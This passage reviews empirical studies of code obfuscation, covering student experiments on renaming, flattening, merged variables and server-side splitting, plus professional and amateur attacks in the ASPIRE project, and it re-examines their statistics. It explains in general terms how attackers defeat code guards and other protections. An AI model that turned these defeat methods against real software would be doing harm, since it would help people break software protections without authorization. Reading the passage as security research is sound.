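In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to each read 12 short functions in JavaScript or Python and write down the exact output for the input given with each one. The students had 75 minutes, paper and a pencil, and could not run the code or look anything up. The functions came from a pool of 20, each with fewer than 15 lines before obfuscation.

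Every function came in five versions: the plain code, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names borrowed from unrelated code, one with altered control flow, and one with both meaningless names and altered control flow. For instance, the misleading version of a function that adds up a number sequence was named `smoothArea`. No student saw two versions of the same function. The students gave 600 answers, of which 36.5% were correct.

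| Version | JavaScript | Python | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43% (29 of 67) | 38% (24 of 64) | 40.46% |
| Meaningless names | 21% (10 of 47) | 53% (31 of 59) | 38.68% |
| Misleading names | 26% (16 of 61) | 50% (30 of 60) | 38.02% |
| Altered control flow | 26% (16 of 62) | 43% (26 of 61) | 34.15% |
| Meaningless names and altered control flow | 16% (10 of 63) | 48% (27 of 56) | 31.09% |

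On average, students spent 140 seconds on a plain function and about a minute longer on an obfuscated one, whichever technique it used. That gives a potency of roughly 0.4, but these averages include the times for wrong answers, unlike those in the Java experiments. Wrong answers were often quick, with a median of 127 seconds compared with 143 for correct ones, so the averages combine careful work with guesses.

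Many students seem to have guessed. One function, given the input 14, returns 927 after a long series of additions. Of the 12 students who saw the plain version or the version with misleading names, one answered correctly, and most of the others wrote 12, 15 or a small number from the Fibonacci sequence. The time limit does not explain this, because 12 questions at 200 seconds each take only 40 minutes.

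Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the last column of the table that people cope better with renaming than with altered control flow, the reverse of the ranking in the Java experiments. They report no significance tests for the differences between versions. A standard test for comparing two proportions, applied to the published counts, gives a p of about 0.12 for the fall from 40.46% to 31.09% and about 0.48 for the difference between meaningless names and altered control flow, so neither is significant. These values are rough because the test ignores the fact that each student gave 12 answers and that some functions were much harder than others.

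Splitting the results by language changes the ranking. In JavaScript, students did slightly worse with meaningless names than with altered control flow, although Nguyen and colleagues write in one summary that control flow did more harm. This difference is also far from significant (p ≈ 0.6). The evidence that obfuscation hurts at all is much stronger in JavaScript, where the drop from plain code to code with both changes has a p below 0.001. The p-values are about 0.015 for meaningless names alone and 0.04 for altered control flow alone, which is weak support after so many comparisons.

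In Python, students did better on every obfuscated version than on plain code. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that readers assumed what a function did from its original names, and traced the code properly when those names were gone. For one function, students who saw the plain version gave the right text but forgot that the output was a list, and fewer students made this mistake with renamed variables. The explanation is plausible, but even the largest gain, from 38% to 53% with meaningless names, may be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). Only about six students saw each version of each function.

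The overall ranking therefore comes from Python alone. The gap in scores is also wider because, by chance, fewer of the answers for meaningless names were in JavaScript, the harder language. If both languages count equally, the scores are 36.9% for meaningless names and 34.2% for altered control flow, and the gap shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to 2.7.

Experience also had different effects in the two languages. Students who had never used Python got 32% of the Python questions right, while those with any experience got just over half. In JavaScript the range was 25% to 30%, which was not a significant difference. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) breaks down the same answers by experience across both languages. The most experienced students led the beginners by 6 percentage points on plain code and by 14 on the version with both changes, so the gap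 widened, whereas Hänsch and colleagues had seen it narrow. With misleading names, the most experienced students got 56% right, compared with 40% on plain code, but that result rests on only 27 answers.

### Why the rankings differ

Part of the disagreement disappears because the experiments used different control-flow techniques. Ceccato and colleagues added branches that never run. Nguyen and colleagues left opaque predicates out and used two obfuscation tools that altered the code in different ways. In the published JavaScript examples, the tool moves operations such as comparison and subtraction into helper functions with meaningless names. Applied to the pricing function from the beginning, this would give something like:

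```javascript
const kXq = {
    'mTz': (a, b) => a * b,
    'wPd': (a, b) => a - b
};

function myFunct(quantity, member) {
    let total = kXq['mTz'](quantity, 0x14);
    if (member)
        total = kXq['wPd'](total, 0x5);
    return total;
}
```

The steps still come in their original order. The reader has to look up what `mTz` and `wPd` do, much as with renamed identifiers, and has to know that `0x14` is hexadecimal for 20. Nguyen and colleagues report that students struggled with such numbers and often gave answers like "0x0". Some of the difficulty the researchers attribute to control flow therefore comes from notation.

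The Python tool put blocks under a dispatcher, as control-flow flattening does. However, in the example that Le and colleagues print, the blocks run in the order they appear on the page, so a reader can follow them from top to bottom. A flattened function with its blocks in random order would probably be harder to follow.

The experiments also differed in their plain versions. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the name of nearly every function with `myFunct`, even in the plain version, so that a name such as "bubblesort" would not reveal the answer. Their renaming therefore removed only the names of variables. In the Java experiments, the plain code also kept all its class and method names, so renaming removed more information.

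Program size alone does not explain the disagreement. Among the short functions, accuracy fell most steeply with length when the control flow was altered, and it rose with length when only the names were meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that longer code gives readers more structure to infer the meaning from. If that pattern continued, control-flow changes would do more harm than renaming in a program of a thousand lines, but the Java results suggest the opposite. The pattern may not hold far beyond 15 lines, and in a long program names also help readers find what they need.

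The programming language may contribute to the difference in results. The JavaScript scores are compatible with the Java ranking, and only the Python scores clearly point to the opposite ranking. But Nguyen and colleagues used different functions and a different obfuscation tool for each language, so they cannot isolate the effect of the language.

The ban on running code probably inflated the apparent potency of control-flow changes more than that of renaming. Anyone who can run a function on a given input can see its output, whatever its control flow looks like, but running a program does not restore its names. The Java experiments do not show how large this effect is, since the students there reported no extra runs to deal with opaque predicates.

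The difference between the tasks is probably the main reason. The students who attacked the racing game had to find a few lines among more than a thousand, and meaningful names are the quickest guide. Those who predicted outputs already had the right function in front of them but had to follow every step correctly, so each extra jump or helper function gave them another chance to make a mistake. If so, renaming hinders attackers most while they are searching, and control-flow changes hinder them most when they have to trace code exactly. The Trento students' complaint that renamed code was hard to find but not hard to understand supports the claim about renaming. The evidence for the claim about control flow is weaker, because altered control flow did not do significantly more harm than renaming even in the tracing task. To test both claims, researchers would need to give the same students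 one program and ask them first to find a function in it and then to predict what it returns.

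## Merged variables, code moved to a server and layered flattening: experiments in C

Renaming and false branches leave a program's values readable and all of its code available to the attacker. Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino and partner institutions tested protections that go further in three experiments with C programs. The students who took part received source code, so the results don't include the effort of decompiling a program or the effect of a protection on the decompiler's output. The researchers treat access to source code as the best case for an attacker.

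### Two values in one variable

*Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Viticchié, Regano and colleagues, 2016) tested merged variables, the technique that packed `member` and `total` into the single number `z` in the pricing function. Fourteen master's students and one PhD student each attacked two programs, one plain and one with merged variables. They had about an hour and 45 minutes for each program.

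The first program, Lotto, has 238 lines and compares seven numbers typed by the user with a winning sequence stored in the code. The students had to find that sequence, which is an ordinary list in the plain version. Merging hides the individual numbers. If an obfuscator packed 7 and 31 into one variable, for example, the code would contain 133143986183, and a student would have to work out that its upper half holds 31 and its lower half 7.

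The other program, Lottery, draws seven numbers between 1 and 39 using a random value from a server. The students had to make it draw only numbers from 1 to 20. They had just 62 lines to read, apart from a communication library, but they could not see the server code, which checked every draw. This task was harder, as the researchers had expected.

| Program | Version | Successful attempts | Average minutes, all attempts | Average efficiency of successful attempts |
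|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotto | Plain | 6 of 6 | 6.5 | 10.75 |
| Lotto | Merged variables | 5 of 7 | 56.4 | 1.61 |
| Lottery | Plain | 3 of 7 | 30.0 | 3.98 |
| Lottery | Merged variables | 1 of 7 | 94.6 | 0.65 |

Viticchié and colleagues report that merging variables cut successful attacks per unit of time by a factor of six. Regano and colleagues later describe this as a sixfold delay, but the average times rose by a factor of 8.7 for Lotto and 3.2 for Lottery, which gives potencies of 7.7 and 2.2.

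The sixfold figure comes from the last column, which averages the speeds of the students who succeeded, apparently in successes per hour. An average of speeds gives most weight to the quickest people. If one student succeeds in 10 minutes and another in 60, their speeds are 6 and 1 per hour. Their average speed is 3.5 per hour, or about 17 minutes per success, but their average time is 35 minutes. The researchers deliberately favored quick attacks, because a program becomes vulnerable as soon as one attacker succeeds.

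This average also leaves out everyone who failed. When time spent on failed attempts is included, the number of successes per unit of time drops about twelvefold for Lotto and ninefold for Lottery. The Lottery ratio is unreliable however it is calculated, because only one student solved the version with merged variables.

The evidence that merging causes a delay is nevertheless strong for such a small experiment. After adjusting for the program and the order of the tasks, the researchers estimated that merging added 55 minutes (p < 0.001). The drop in successes from 9 of 13 attempts to 6 of 14 was not significant (p = 0.107), which the researchers attribute to the small sample.

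The size of the potency is harder to interpret because finding an ordinary list in 238 lines takes only a few minutes, so almost any obstacle multiplies the time. Adding 50 minutes to Lotto's 6.5 gives a potency of 7.7, but adding them to a five-hour analysis would give about 0.17. Merging variables could therefore have a much lower potency in a program where finding the right code takes hours, unless the attacker has to unpack many more values there.

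When the students faced merged variables, they used the debugger more and spent more of their time running the program. This fits the common view that hiding data works better against static analysis than against dynamic analysis. If a program separates two merged numbers before it compares them with the user's input, an attacker who pauses it at that point can read both.

### Moving code to a server

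Client/server code splitting moves only the sensitive part of a program to a server, whereas Alice, the developer in the example from Collberg and colleagues, could have kept her whole program on her own server. The developer marks the lines to protect, and a tool moves them to the server and replaces them in the customer's copy with messages that send the inputs and fetch the results.

In *Empirical Assessment of the Effort Needed to Attack Programs*, Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2019) tested this with 87 master's students and SpaceGame, an open-source game of 1,873 lines. Each key press moves a spaceship by one character, and the students had two hours to make it move by two. In the plain version, one function lists eight directions and adds or subtracts 1 for each, so changing every 1 to a 2 is enough.

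The researchers split this function in two ways. In one version, a single large piece, the whole list of directions, went to the server. In the other, the list stayed in the customer's copy but the server carried out the individual steps. Simplified, the code for moving north looks like this:

```c
// plain
case N: row = row - 1; break;

// one large piece on the server
send(row); send(column); send(direction);
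row = ask(); column = ask();

// small pieces on the server
case N: wait_for_server(1); break;
```

The version with one large piece contains 5 messages to or from the server, while the version with small pieces contains 17 because the two sides have to stay synchronized.

An attacker cannot recover the missing lines by reading the customer's copy. But that copy still controls how the server's answers are used, so an attacker can make it request each move twice or alter the position it receives. The table distinguishes students who changed the movement function itself from those who changed the code around it. The counts for each approach are derived from the published odds. Two students did not describe their approach clearly enough to classify.

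| Version | Successful students | Average minutes | Changed the function | Changed the code around it | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 25 of 28 (89%) | 94 | 13 of 15 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| One large piece on the server | 20 of 30 (67%) | 93 | 1 of 5 | 14 of 15 | 5 of 9 |
| Small pieces on the server | 15 of 29 (52%) | 99 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 15 | 4 of 5 |

Viticchié and colleagues report that splitting lowered the odds of success by a factor of 3.4 with one large piece on the server and 5.3 with small pieces. The counts in the table give larger factors, 4.2 and 7.8. The published statistical model implies a success rate of 85% on plain code, while the table gives 89%, so the model seems to rest on slightly different data.

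The researchers' conclusion that small pieces protect better than one large piece is less certain. They compared each version with plain code rather than with each other. A standard test comparing the two versions directly (15 successes out of 29 against 20 out of 30) gives a p of about 0.24, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The success rates for one approach give some support to the researchers' conclusion. Students who changed the code surrounding the server piece nearly always succeeded when that piece was large, but only about half did when there were several small pieces. The researchers suspect that the additional messages make the program harder to alter because an attacker has to guess more about what the server is doing. But the students chose their own approaches, and stronger students may have chosen differently from weaker ones.

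Average times did not differ significantly between the versions, so the experiment does not show that splitting increases attack time, although Regano and colleagues cite it as evidence that it does. It does not rule out a delay either, because students with plain code already used an average of 94 of the 120 minutes, which left room for an increase of at most 26. The researchers observed that students tended to use all the time they had to finish and check their changes. When the time limit is this tight, a protection that slows people down mainly lowers their success rate.

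### Flattening in two variants and both together

Regano and colleagues ran the largest of the three experiments, with 152 master's students. It tested layered protection, which applies several techniques to the same code in the hope that they reinforce each other. The researchers knew of no earlier experiment that had measured how layering affects people's success or speed.

They used Tigress, an obfuscator for C, to apply two variants of control-flow flattening. One divides the code into smaller blocks first, so the dispatcher has more cases. The other uses opaque predicates to hide which block comes next. Both are easy to see in one step of the flattened pricing function:

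```c
// ordinary flattening
case 7: total = total - 5; next = 4; break;

// smaller blocks
case 7: t = total; next = 9; break;
case 9: total = t - 5; next = 4; break;

// hidden next block
case 7: total = total - 5;
        next = 4 + q * q * r * r % 4; break;
```

In the last version, `r` equals `q + 1`, as in the earlier opaque predicate, so the remainder is 0 and `next` is always 4. A reader who does not notice this has to consider four possible values. The layered version used smaller blocks and also hid which block came next.

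The students worked on three small programs, each with a planted bug. A quiz on mental arithmetic rejected correct answers because an added operation altered the stored result just before the comparison. A program that writes numbers as words printed "three" for 2. A tic-tac-toe game changed the board after the player won, so that the computer won instead. The bugs were obvious to anyone who ran the programs and took only a trivial edit to fix, so the students' work was nearly all in understanding the code well enough to find the right place to edit.

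Every protected version, single or layered, also hid its text by assembling each message while running, so a student could not find the quiz's faulty comparison by searching for "Wrong!". This removed an important shortcut, because most experienced reverse engineers begin with strings.

Each student began with a 40-minute warm-up on one of the programs in plain form. They then had 70 minutes for each of the other two programs, one with a single variant of flattening and the other with both, in either order. The students could use any debugger or editor they knew, but no AI tools. They were competent C programmers, but 89% had less than three months' experience of reverse engineering. The researchers ran automated tests on every repaired program and reviewed cases where the result contradicted the student's own report.

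The table gives the length of each version and the share of students who fixed it.

| Program | Plain | Smaller blocks | Hidden next block | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic quiz | 219 lines | 426 lines, 76% | 361 lines, 64% | 1,024 lines, 33% |
| Numbers to words | 274 lines | 373 lines, 81% | 349 lines, 64% | 629 lines, 62% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 162 lines | 259 lines, 69% | 255 lines, 88% | 586 lines, 52% |

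### A fivefold drop in the odds

The single variants, smaller blocks and hidden next blocks, did not differ significantly from each other. Layering them reduced the odds of success by a factor of 5.4 compared with smaller blocks alone, and by a factor of almost three compared with hidden next blocks alone.

These ratios can make the effect look larger than it was. The percentages in the table correspond to 58 successes in 77 attempts with smaller blocks (75%), 54 in 75 with hidden next blocks (72%) and 74 in 152 with both (49%). Based on these totals, the odds of success fell by a factor of about 3 when both were used. The published ratio of 5.4 comes from a model that estimates the change for a given student, and such estimates are usually larger than those from pooled totals when people differ in ability. Regano and colleagues write that layering reduced the success rate by three to six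 times, but those factors apply to the odds. Even in the quiz, where layering had the largest effect, the success rate fell from 76% to 33%, a factor of 2.3.

The table of model results has a misprint that reverses the effect of layering. It gives the coefficient as 1.685, which would mean that layering raised the odds of success more than fivefold. The coefficient must be −1.685, because the test statistic in the same row is negative (−3.910) and the text uses −1.69. The error remains in the journal version. The text also reverses the comparison between programs. It gives the quiz twice the odds of success, but students' odds of fixing either of the other programs were actually about twice their odds of fixing the quiz.

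Much of the effect comes from the quiz program. In the other two programs combined, about 75% of attempts on a single variant succeeded, compared with 57% on the layered version, which is still a clear drop. But for the program that writes numbers as words, the layered version was hardly more effective than hidden next blocks alone.

### Only six more minutes for those who succeeded

Among successful attempts, layering added about six minutes (14%) compared with smaller blocks and about two minutes (5%) compared with hidden next blocks. The p-value for the six-minute difference is 0.050, exactly on the usual threshold. Regano and colleagues call this delay significant in their results but not in their conclusion.

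Students were about 7.5 minutes faster on their second protected program than on their first, and some wrote that the code looked familiar. Practice on one flattened program saved more time than the extra layer added. This protection might therefore slow professional attackers who have seen many such programs less than it slowed the students, although the experiment cannot show how much less.

The six minutes also understate the delay, because they exclude the students who ran out of time. Fewer than half of the attempts on layered code succeeded, so a typical student would have needed more than 70 minutes. A rough calculation can assume that successful attempts took 41 minutes with smaller blocks and 47 with both variants, in line with the published estimates, and that every student who failed would have succeeded at the 70-minute limit. The averages would then be about 48 and 59 minutes,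 a difference of 22%. The true delay is probably longer, because students who failed would have needed more than 70 minutes and more of them were working on layered code. If failed attempts instead count as 70 minutes spent without a result, layering nearly doubles the working time per success.

The students' reports support this interpretation. In *Empirical assessment of the code comprehension effort needed to attack programs*, the journal version of the study, Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2026) analyzed 456 descriptions of how students had worked and set aside 83 as incoherent. Some students traced the bug backward from the faulty output, and others followed the program forward from its start. Neither group did better, as Mantovani and colleagues had also found with binaries. Successful students worked in similar ways whatever the program, while those who failed varied more.

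Layering did not noticeably change the students' approach. The researchers infer that it slowed the same steps, and that some of the students who failed might have succeeded with more time. Merged variables and code splitting instead led students to rely more on the debugger or to work around the missing code. Six extra minutes spent on the same steps may not be a good predictor of the delay from a protection that forces an attacker to change methods.

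### No measured comparison with plain code

The researchers compared code with one variant of flattening to code with both. Plain code appeared only in the warm-up, which they left out of their tests. The warm-up would make a poor comparison anyway because it always came first, lasted 40 minutes instead of 70, and used programs with readable text.

The experiment therefore measures what a further layer adds to code that is already flattened and has hidden text. It cannot give the potency of flattening as Collberg and colleagues defined it, because that requires the effort for the original program. If flattening once had already doubled the students' time, the further 14% would come on top of that, and the doubling would not appear in the results. Because the results cover only the extra effort from one particular additional layer, Regano and colleagues describe them too broadly as a "human-centred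 baseline" for the extra effort that obfuscation causes.

It is also unclear why the additional layer worked. The researchers suspect that different techniques make different parts of understanding harder, but they note that layering also made the code longer and more complex than either variant did alone, which could also explain the results. An experiment could test these explanations by comparing the layered version with a program of the same length that used only one variant more heavily.

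### What code size predicted

Regano and colleagues also tested whether complexity metrics predict how people perform. They calculated the number of lines, the number of branches and the cyclomatic complexity of every version. The three metrics were almost perfectly correlated, so they used the number of lines to represent all three.

Longer programs had lower success rates. According to the fitted model, 100 extra lines reduce the odds of success by about 27%. This is equivalent to about a 24-fold reduction for a thousand extra lines, but only one version had more than a thousand lines.

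The researchers measured how well predictions separated successes from failures, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Predictions based on code size scored 0.894. Predictions based on which program and protection each student had scored 0.897, a difference well within chance. Predictions based on students' results in two C programming tests scored only 0.70 and 0.71.

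Regano and colleagues call this the first scientific evidence that code quality metrics are related to people's success in understanding obfuscated code. Their data do show this relation, but it rests on nine versions of three programs, and the three longest versions are the three layered ones. Among the six versions with a single variant, length predicts success poorly. The two shortest, both versions of tic-tac-toe, had success rates of 88% and 69%, while the longest of the six, at 426 lines, had 76%. The number of lines may therefore largely reflect whether a program was layered.

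Code size did not predict how long successful attempts took. The model estimated 1.5 extra minutes per thousand lines, but this effect was not significant (p = 0.77). Tic-tac-toe was the shortest program under every protection, yet fixing it took 11 minutes longer than fixing the quiz. The researchers could not explain this by the program's complexity and suspected that something in the game's logic was responsible.

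The original definition of potency is therefore a misleading measure of delay here. With cyclomatic complexity as the measure of effort, the quiz has a potency of 1.6 with smaller blocks and 5.7 with both variants. The second version is 2.6 times as complex as the first, but successful students in the experiment as a whole took about 14% longer.

The time limit may explain part of the contrast between the results for success and time. The slowest students count as failures, so even if code size predicted the full delay, much of that relation would appear in the success rate. The experiment shows that size poorly predicts the times of students who finished, but not that it is unrelated to the time all students would have needed.

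An earlier experiment with binaries seems to contradict the finding about success. Viticchié and colleagues describe *An empirical examination of the reverse engineering process for binary files* (Sutherland, Kalb and colleagues, 2006) as the first study to assess reverse engineering with human participants. They report that participants with more expertise gave more correct answers, but that source code metrics were unsuitable for estimating how long attacks on a binary would take.

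The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Sutherland and colleagues rejected the metrics as a measure of delay, and Regano and colleagues also found no relation between them and time. The positive result concerns success within a fixed time limit.

The students in Turin read the same source code that the researchers had measured, whereas someone who attacks a binary reads what the compiler and the analysis tools produce from the source. A long source file can compile to a short binary, and one line of source can become many instructions. Mantovani and colleagues found that even the length of the machine code is only a weak guide to reading time.

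For binaries, it would be fairer to calculate the metrics from the disassembly or the decompiler's output, because an attacker reads these. But Regano and colleagues warn that this may be impossible for some obfuscated programs, even with the most advanced disassemblers.

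## Professional attackers against heavily protected programs

The students who attacked the C programs had at most two hours for each and could read the source code. A professional attacker usually gets a binary, often with several protections, and may spend weeks on it. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) studied three attacks of this kind. *Understanding the Behaviour of Hackers while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2019) added a public contest.

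Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 experiments and user studies in *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students*. Apart from this work, they found none in which professional testers attacked protected machine code for long enough to use their advanced skills while researchers documented their methods.

### A month with three commercial applications

The attacks were part of ASPIRE, a European research project that developed software protections and tools for combining them. The project aimed to make attacks too laborious to seem worthwhile, according to the EU's summary of it, CORDIS's *Combined protections for greater security in mobile apps*. Three security companies each supplied an Android application, and their experts chose the combination of protections they considered most effective for it.

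| Application | Company | Lines of source code | Types of protection | Attackers' goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media player | Nagravision | 6,487 | 5 | Defeat a copy protection |
| License manager | SafeNet | 58,283 | 6 | Forge a valid license key |
| One-time password system | Gemalto | 338,103 | 3 | Generate valid passwords without valid credentials |

The line counts cover the whole application before protection, but the tools protected only the libraries that held the sensitive parts.

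ASPIRE's tools could apply flattening, virtualization, data obfuscation and client/server splitting. They could also add protections that leave the code as readable as before but make it harder to run or alter freely. Anti-debugging keeps an attacker from attaching a debugger. Code guards calculate a checksum of the program's code and react if it has changed. Code mobility leaves pieces of code out of the program file and downloads them from a server when needed. With remote attestation, the program must regularly send a server proof that nobody has tampered with it.

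The attackers came from firms that the three companies regularly hired to test their products, and the companies' own analysts worked with them. Each team worked full-time for 30 days on its company's application and then wrote a report. Neither paper reports whether any team reached its goal. CORDIS states only that the project found "room for improvement in the effectiveness of some protections."

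### From written reports to a model of an attack

Ceccato and colleagues asked the teams to cover six topics, including the obstacles they met, their changes of strategy and the share of time they spent on each activity. The teams wrote in their own way, and none gave the time shares.

Seven researchers read the reports independently and gave a short, general label to every passage about how the attackers understood the code. For example, the media player's attackers wrote that the program was already running under a debugger, which prevented them from attaching their own. One researcher labeled this as a guess about the purpose of the protection. Of the 459 labels, 279 belong to the report on the media player, the most detailed one, so the results depend heavily on one team's account.

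In two conference calls, the researchers agreed on a common set of concepts and looked for relations between them, such as one step causing another or being a condition for it. They recorded which labels supported each relation.

The attack they describe starts with a search for the small part of the program that holds the asset, such as a secret key. As in the interviews by Votipka and colleagues, attackers search for strings, system calls, and libraries they recognize. They form a hypothesis about what protects the asset and test it with further analysis. One team wrote a small program with the same suspected protection to study it separately. The attackers then estimate how much work each possible attack would take, choose one, and adapt or write the tools for it. If the attack fails, the reason for the failure often suggests a new hypothesis.

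### Undoing a protection or going around it

Attackers need to understand a protection well enough to identify it, but they do not always need to remove it. Ceccato and colleagues distinguish four ways to defeat one. An invented code guard shows the difference:

```c
if (checksum(program_code) != 48213)
    exit(1);
```

An attacker who changes the program also changes its checksum, so the program stops.

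| Approach | What it means | Against this code guard |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | Return the code to its unprotected form | Delete the check |
| Overcome | Leave the protection running but control its effect | Run the program in an emulator that shows the check an unaltered copy of the code |
| Work around | Write code that replaces part of the program | Substitute a checksum function that always returns 48213 |
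| Bypass | Use a debugger without changing the code | Pause at the comparison and enter 48213 by hand |

Attackers can also avoid the problem by choosing an attack that the protection does not affect. Here, they could read a secret from memory without altering the program.

Whether attackers undo a protection or overcome it depends mainly on how much effort they expect each to take. In 2017, Ceccato and colleagues wrote that attackers usually regard undoing a protection as difficult and laborious and prefer to overcome it. In the extended paper, they wrote only that attackers overcome protections "in some cases." Neither paper counts how often the teams chose each approach, so the preference is an interpretation of three reports.

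With good tools, undoing a protection can take little effort. The team attacking the license manager identified opaque predicates partly through symbolic execution, in which a tool treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which branches can run. Such a tool might show that the tripling in the pricing function never happens, without the analyst having to notice the arithmetic. The team also wrote a program to load the protected library and call its functions directly, which let them study the library's behavior without running the rest of the application.

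These choices matter for potency, which concerns the effort to *understand* a program. For instance, an attacker can copy a self-decrypting program's code after decryption without learning how the encryption works. The encryption would then delay the attacker much less than understanding it would.

When attackers build tools, the delay also depends on how many programs they attack. Suppose a protected program takes 20 hours to analyze by hand, or 2 hours with a tool that takes 40 hours to write. The tool saves time only if the attacker analyzes at least three such programs. A student with an hour or two for a single program has no reason to write it.

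Ceccato and colleagues conclude that the effort attackers expect matters even more than the theoretical strength of a protection, because attackers abandon attacks that look like too much work. They therefore recommend even weak protections such as renaming. The reports show attackers estimating effort but don't give hours, so these estimates can't be compared with the work a protection actually caused. Professionals with a month's contract may also give up less easily than someone looking for a quick profit.

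### Eight small programs and one successful amateur

For the public challenge, the ASPIRE researchers wrote eight small programs and published them online as binaries. Each compared the user's input with a hidden key of 64 random characters. The first person to find the key received €200 in return for explaining the attack in an email interview.

All eight programs had opaque predicates, flattening and code guards. The table gives the main protections that distinguished them.

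| Challenge | Lines of source code | Main additional protections | Order solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | Anti-debugging, code downloaded from a server | Unsolved |
| 2 | 94 | Key stored as encoded numbers | 3rd |
| 3 | 98 | Encoded numbers, anti-debugging | 4th |
| 4 | 126 | Virtualization | 5th |
| 5 | 117 | Encryption that hides its own key, anti-debugging | 1st |
| 6 | 209 | Remote attestation, code downloaded from a server | Unsolved |
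| 7 | 164 | Tangled control flow, anti-debugging | 2nd |
| 8 | 78 | Key check split between program and server | Unsolved |

The binaries were much larger than these line counts suggest, with up to 5 megabytes of code, because the tools mixed protection code into the program's own instructions.

One person solved all five of the challenges that were broken. He was an experienced amateur who used publicly available tools. To defeat the code guards, he ran an unaltered copy of a program, read the correct checksums in a debugger and supplied them to his altered copy. In another attack, he noticed that the encryption handled each 16-byte block separately, and then tried possible values. He also recognized protections from earlier challenges and reused methods that had worked.

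Ceccato and colleagues call the fourth challenge the most complicated of the five to break. The researchers had based its virtual machine on an interpreter whose source code was public, and the amateur compared the decompiled program with that code to find what they had changed. He could not have used this shortcut if they had written the interpreter from scratch.

The three unsolved challenges all relied on a server. This is consistent with the reasoning behind code splitting, but it is weak evidence that servers stop attackers, because some of these programs may not have worked properly for the winner. He reported a problem in a networking library, which he blamed on his own device.

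Challenge 8 looks easier than its result suggests. The program sent the key to the server one character at a time, moving to the next character only after the server confirmed the current one. An attacker could have guessed each character separately, in at most 64 × 62 = 3,968 tries, unless the server limited them. Perhaps few people made a serious attempt for €200, but Ceccato and colleagues do not report how many tried.

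The researchers labeled the amateur's interview with the concepts they had drawn from the professionals' reports and added new ones only where none fitted. Of the 169 concepts in the final list, 70 appeared in both studies, 76 only in the professionals' reports and 23 only in the amateur's interview. The professionals spent a lot of effort on making their attacks automatic and repeatable, while the amateur did more by hand. Some of the professionals' methods involved modifying the operating system.

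Skill is only one possible reason for this difference. Ceccato and colleagues note that the tasks could also explain it, since the professionals faced far larger programs and had to document the protections for a client, while the amateur only had to be first. They warn against generalizing from this comparison to other professionals and amateurs.

### Why the hours are missing

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had helped run the ASPIRE study, describe the companies' conditions for taking part. The researchers had to interfere as little as possible with the attackers' work. They could not record screens or video, and had to accept free-form reports instead of structured questionnaires. They had to keep the reports confidential, along with the attackers' names and how many there were. The companies could also veto the publication of sensitive details, which led to 11 omissions in the extended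 paper. Managers feared that adversaries could exploit knowledge of their experts' skills and preferred methods.

Independent attackers can have a similar concern. Several of the same researchers later launched the Grand Reverse Engineering Challenge, which offered $10,000 in prize money to participants who installed software that recorded their work. One Reddit user dismissed the offer as "10k to sell my techniques to denuvo", referring to a company that sells protection tools. It is unclear from one comment how common this view is, but the objection is reasonable. If a vendor learns to block a technique, it stops being useful against future programs. The people who agree to be recorded may therefore be those with the least valuable techniques, which would bias even a well-funded experiment.

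Under these conditions, the researchers gathered good evidence of what professionals do but almost none of how long it takes. The limit of 30 calendar days cannot be converted into hours of work because the team sizes are secret. A month of full-time work is roughly 170 hours for one person but 850 for five. The researchers asked the amateur how long he had spent on each challenge, but they published no times. The contest website recorded when he submitted each solution, but not how many hours he had worked on it.

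Even complete timesheets would not have been enough to measure the potency of the protections, because nobody attacked unprotected versions of the same applications. De Sutter's lecture *Software Protection Evaluation* (2017) described experiments with students as "cheap but representative?" and those with experts as "expensive, but controlled?" The ASPIRE study gives reason to doubt that experiments with experts are controlled, since its teams, applications and protections all differed at once.

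### Timing people on virtualized code

Virtualization is one of the strongest protections in common use, but there are few measurements of the delay it causes. Kuang and colleagues (2018) tested it by asking 15 participants, including students with practical experience of reverse engineering, to locate three things in a protected binary of 1,357 instructions. Zhang and colleagues list a duration of 72 hours for this experiment. That figure cannot be used as a measure of delay, because their list mixes time limits with the times people needed and omits success rates.

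Mo, Tan and colleagues (2026) report both times and success rates in *ShieldedCode*. They trained a language model to turn C functions into virtualized code and compared its output with that of the commercial products VMProtect and Themida. Twelve graduate students in computer security analyzed 20 functions, and three professional reverse engineers took part to validate the results. The task was to work out what each function did and write equivalent pseudocode. The last column of the table applies the potency formula to the published times, which cover successful attempts only.

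| Protection | Success rate | Average time, successes only | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.3 minutes | – |
| VMProtect | 67% | 3.4 hours | 15.6 |
| Themida | 58% | 3.9 hours | 18.0 |
| ShieldedCode | 17% | 14.7 hours | 70.7 |

These potencies are far higher than those in the student experiments on other protections, where merged variables had the highest potency, 7.7. They would be even higher if the calculations included the people who failed.

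But these times are inconsistent with the description of the experiment. Mo and colleagues write that participants had a fixed 30 to 45 minutes per function, so no successful attempt on a single function could have taken 3.4 hours, let alone 14.7. The averages are also unlikely to be totals for all 20 functions. At 45 minutes each, the maximum total would be 15 hours, and with an average of 14.7 hours and the published standard deviation of 5.3, some participants almost certainly exceeded it. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and the potencies in the table should not be used until someone does.

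The success rates are more plausible, but they probably rest on very few people. They match 8, 7 and 2 successes out of 12, which would fit one result per student, although Mo and colleagues do not publish the counts. If so, the average of 14.7 hours comes from two students. A standard test on these counts gives p of about 0.04 for ShieldedCode versus VMProtect and 0.09 for ShieldedCode versus Themida. The paper does not report the professionals' results separately or explain who analyzed which version of a function.

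Mo and colleagues were also testing their own protection and had an interest in showing that it beat the commercial products. They therefore had little reason to exaggerate the strength of VMProtect and Themida, so the drop from 100% to around 60% is the more credible part of the result.

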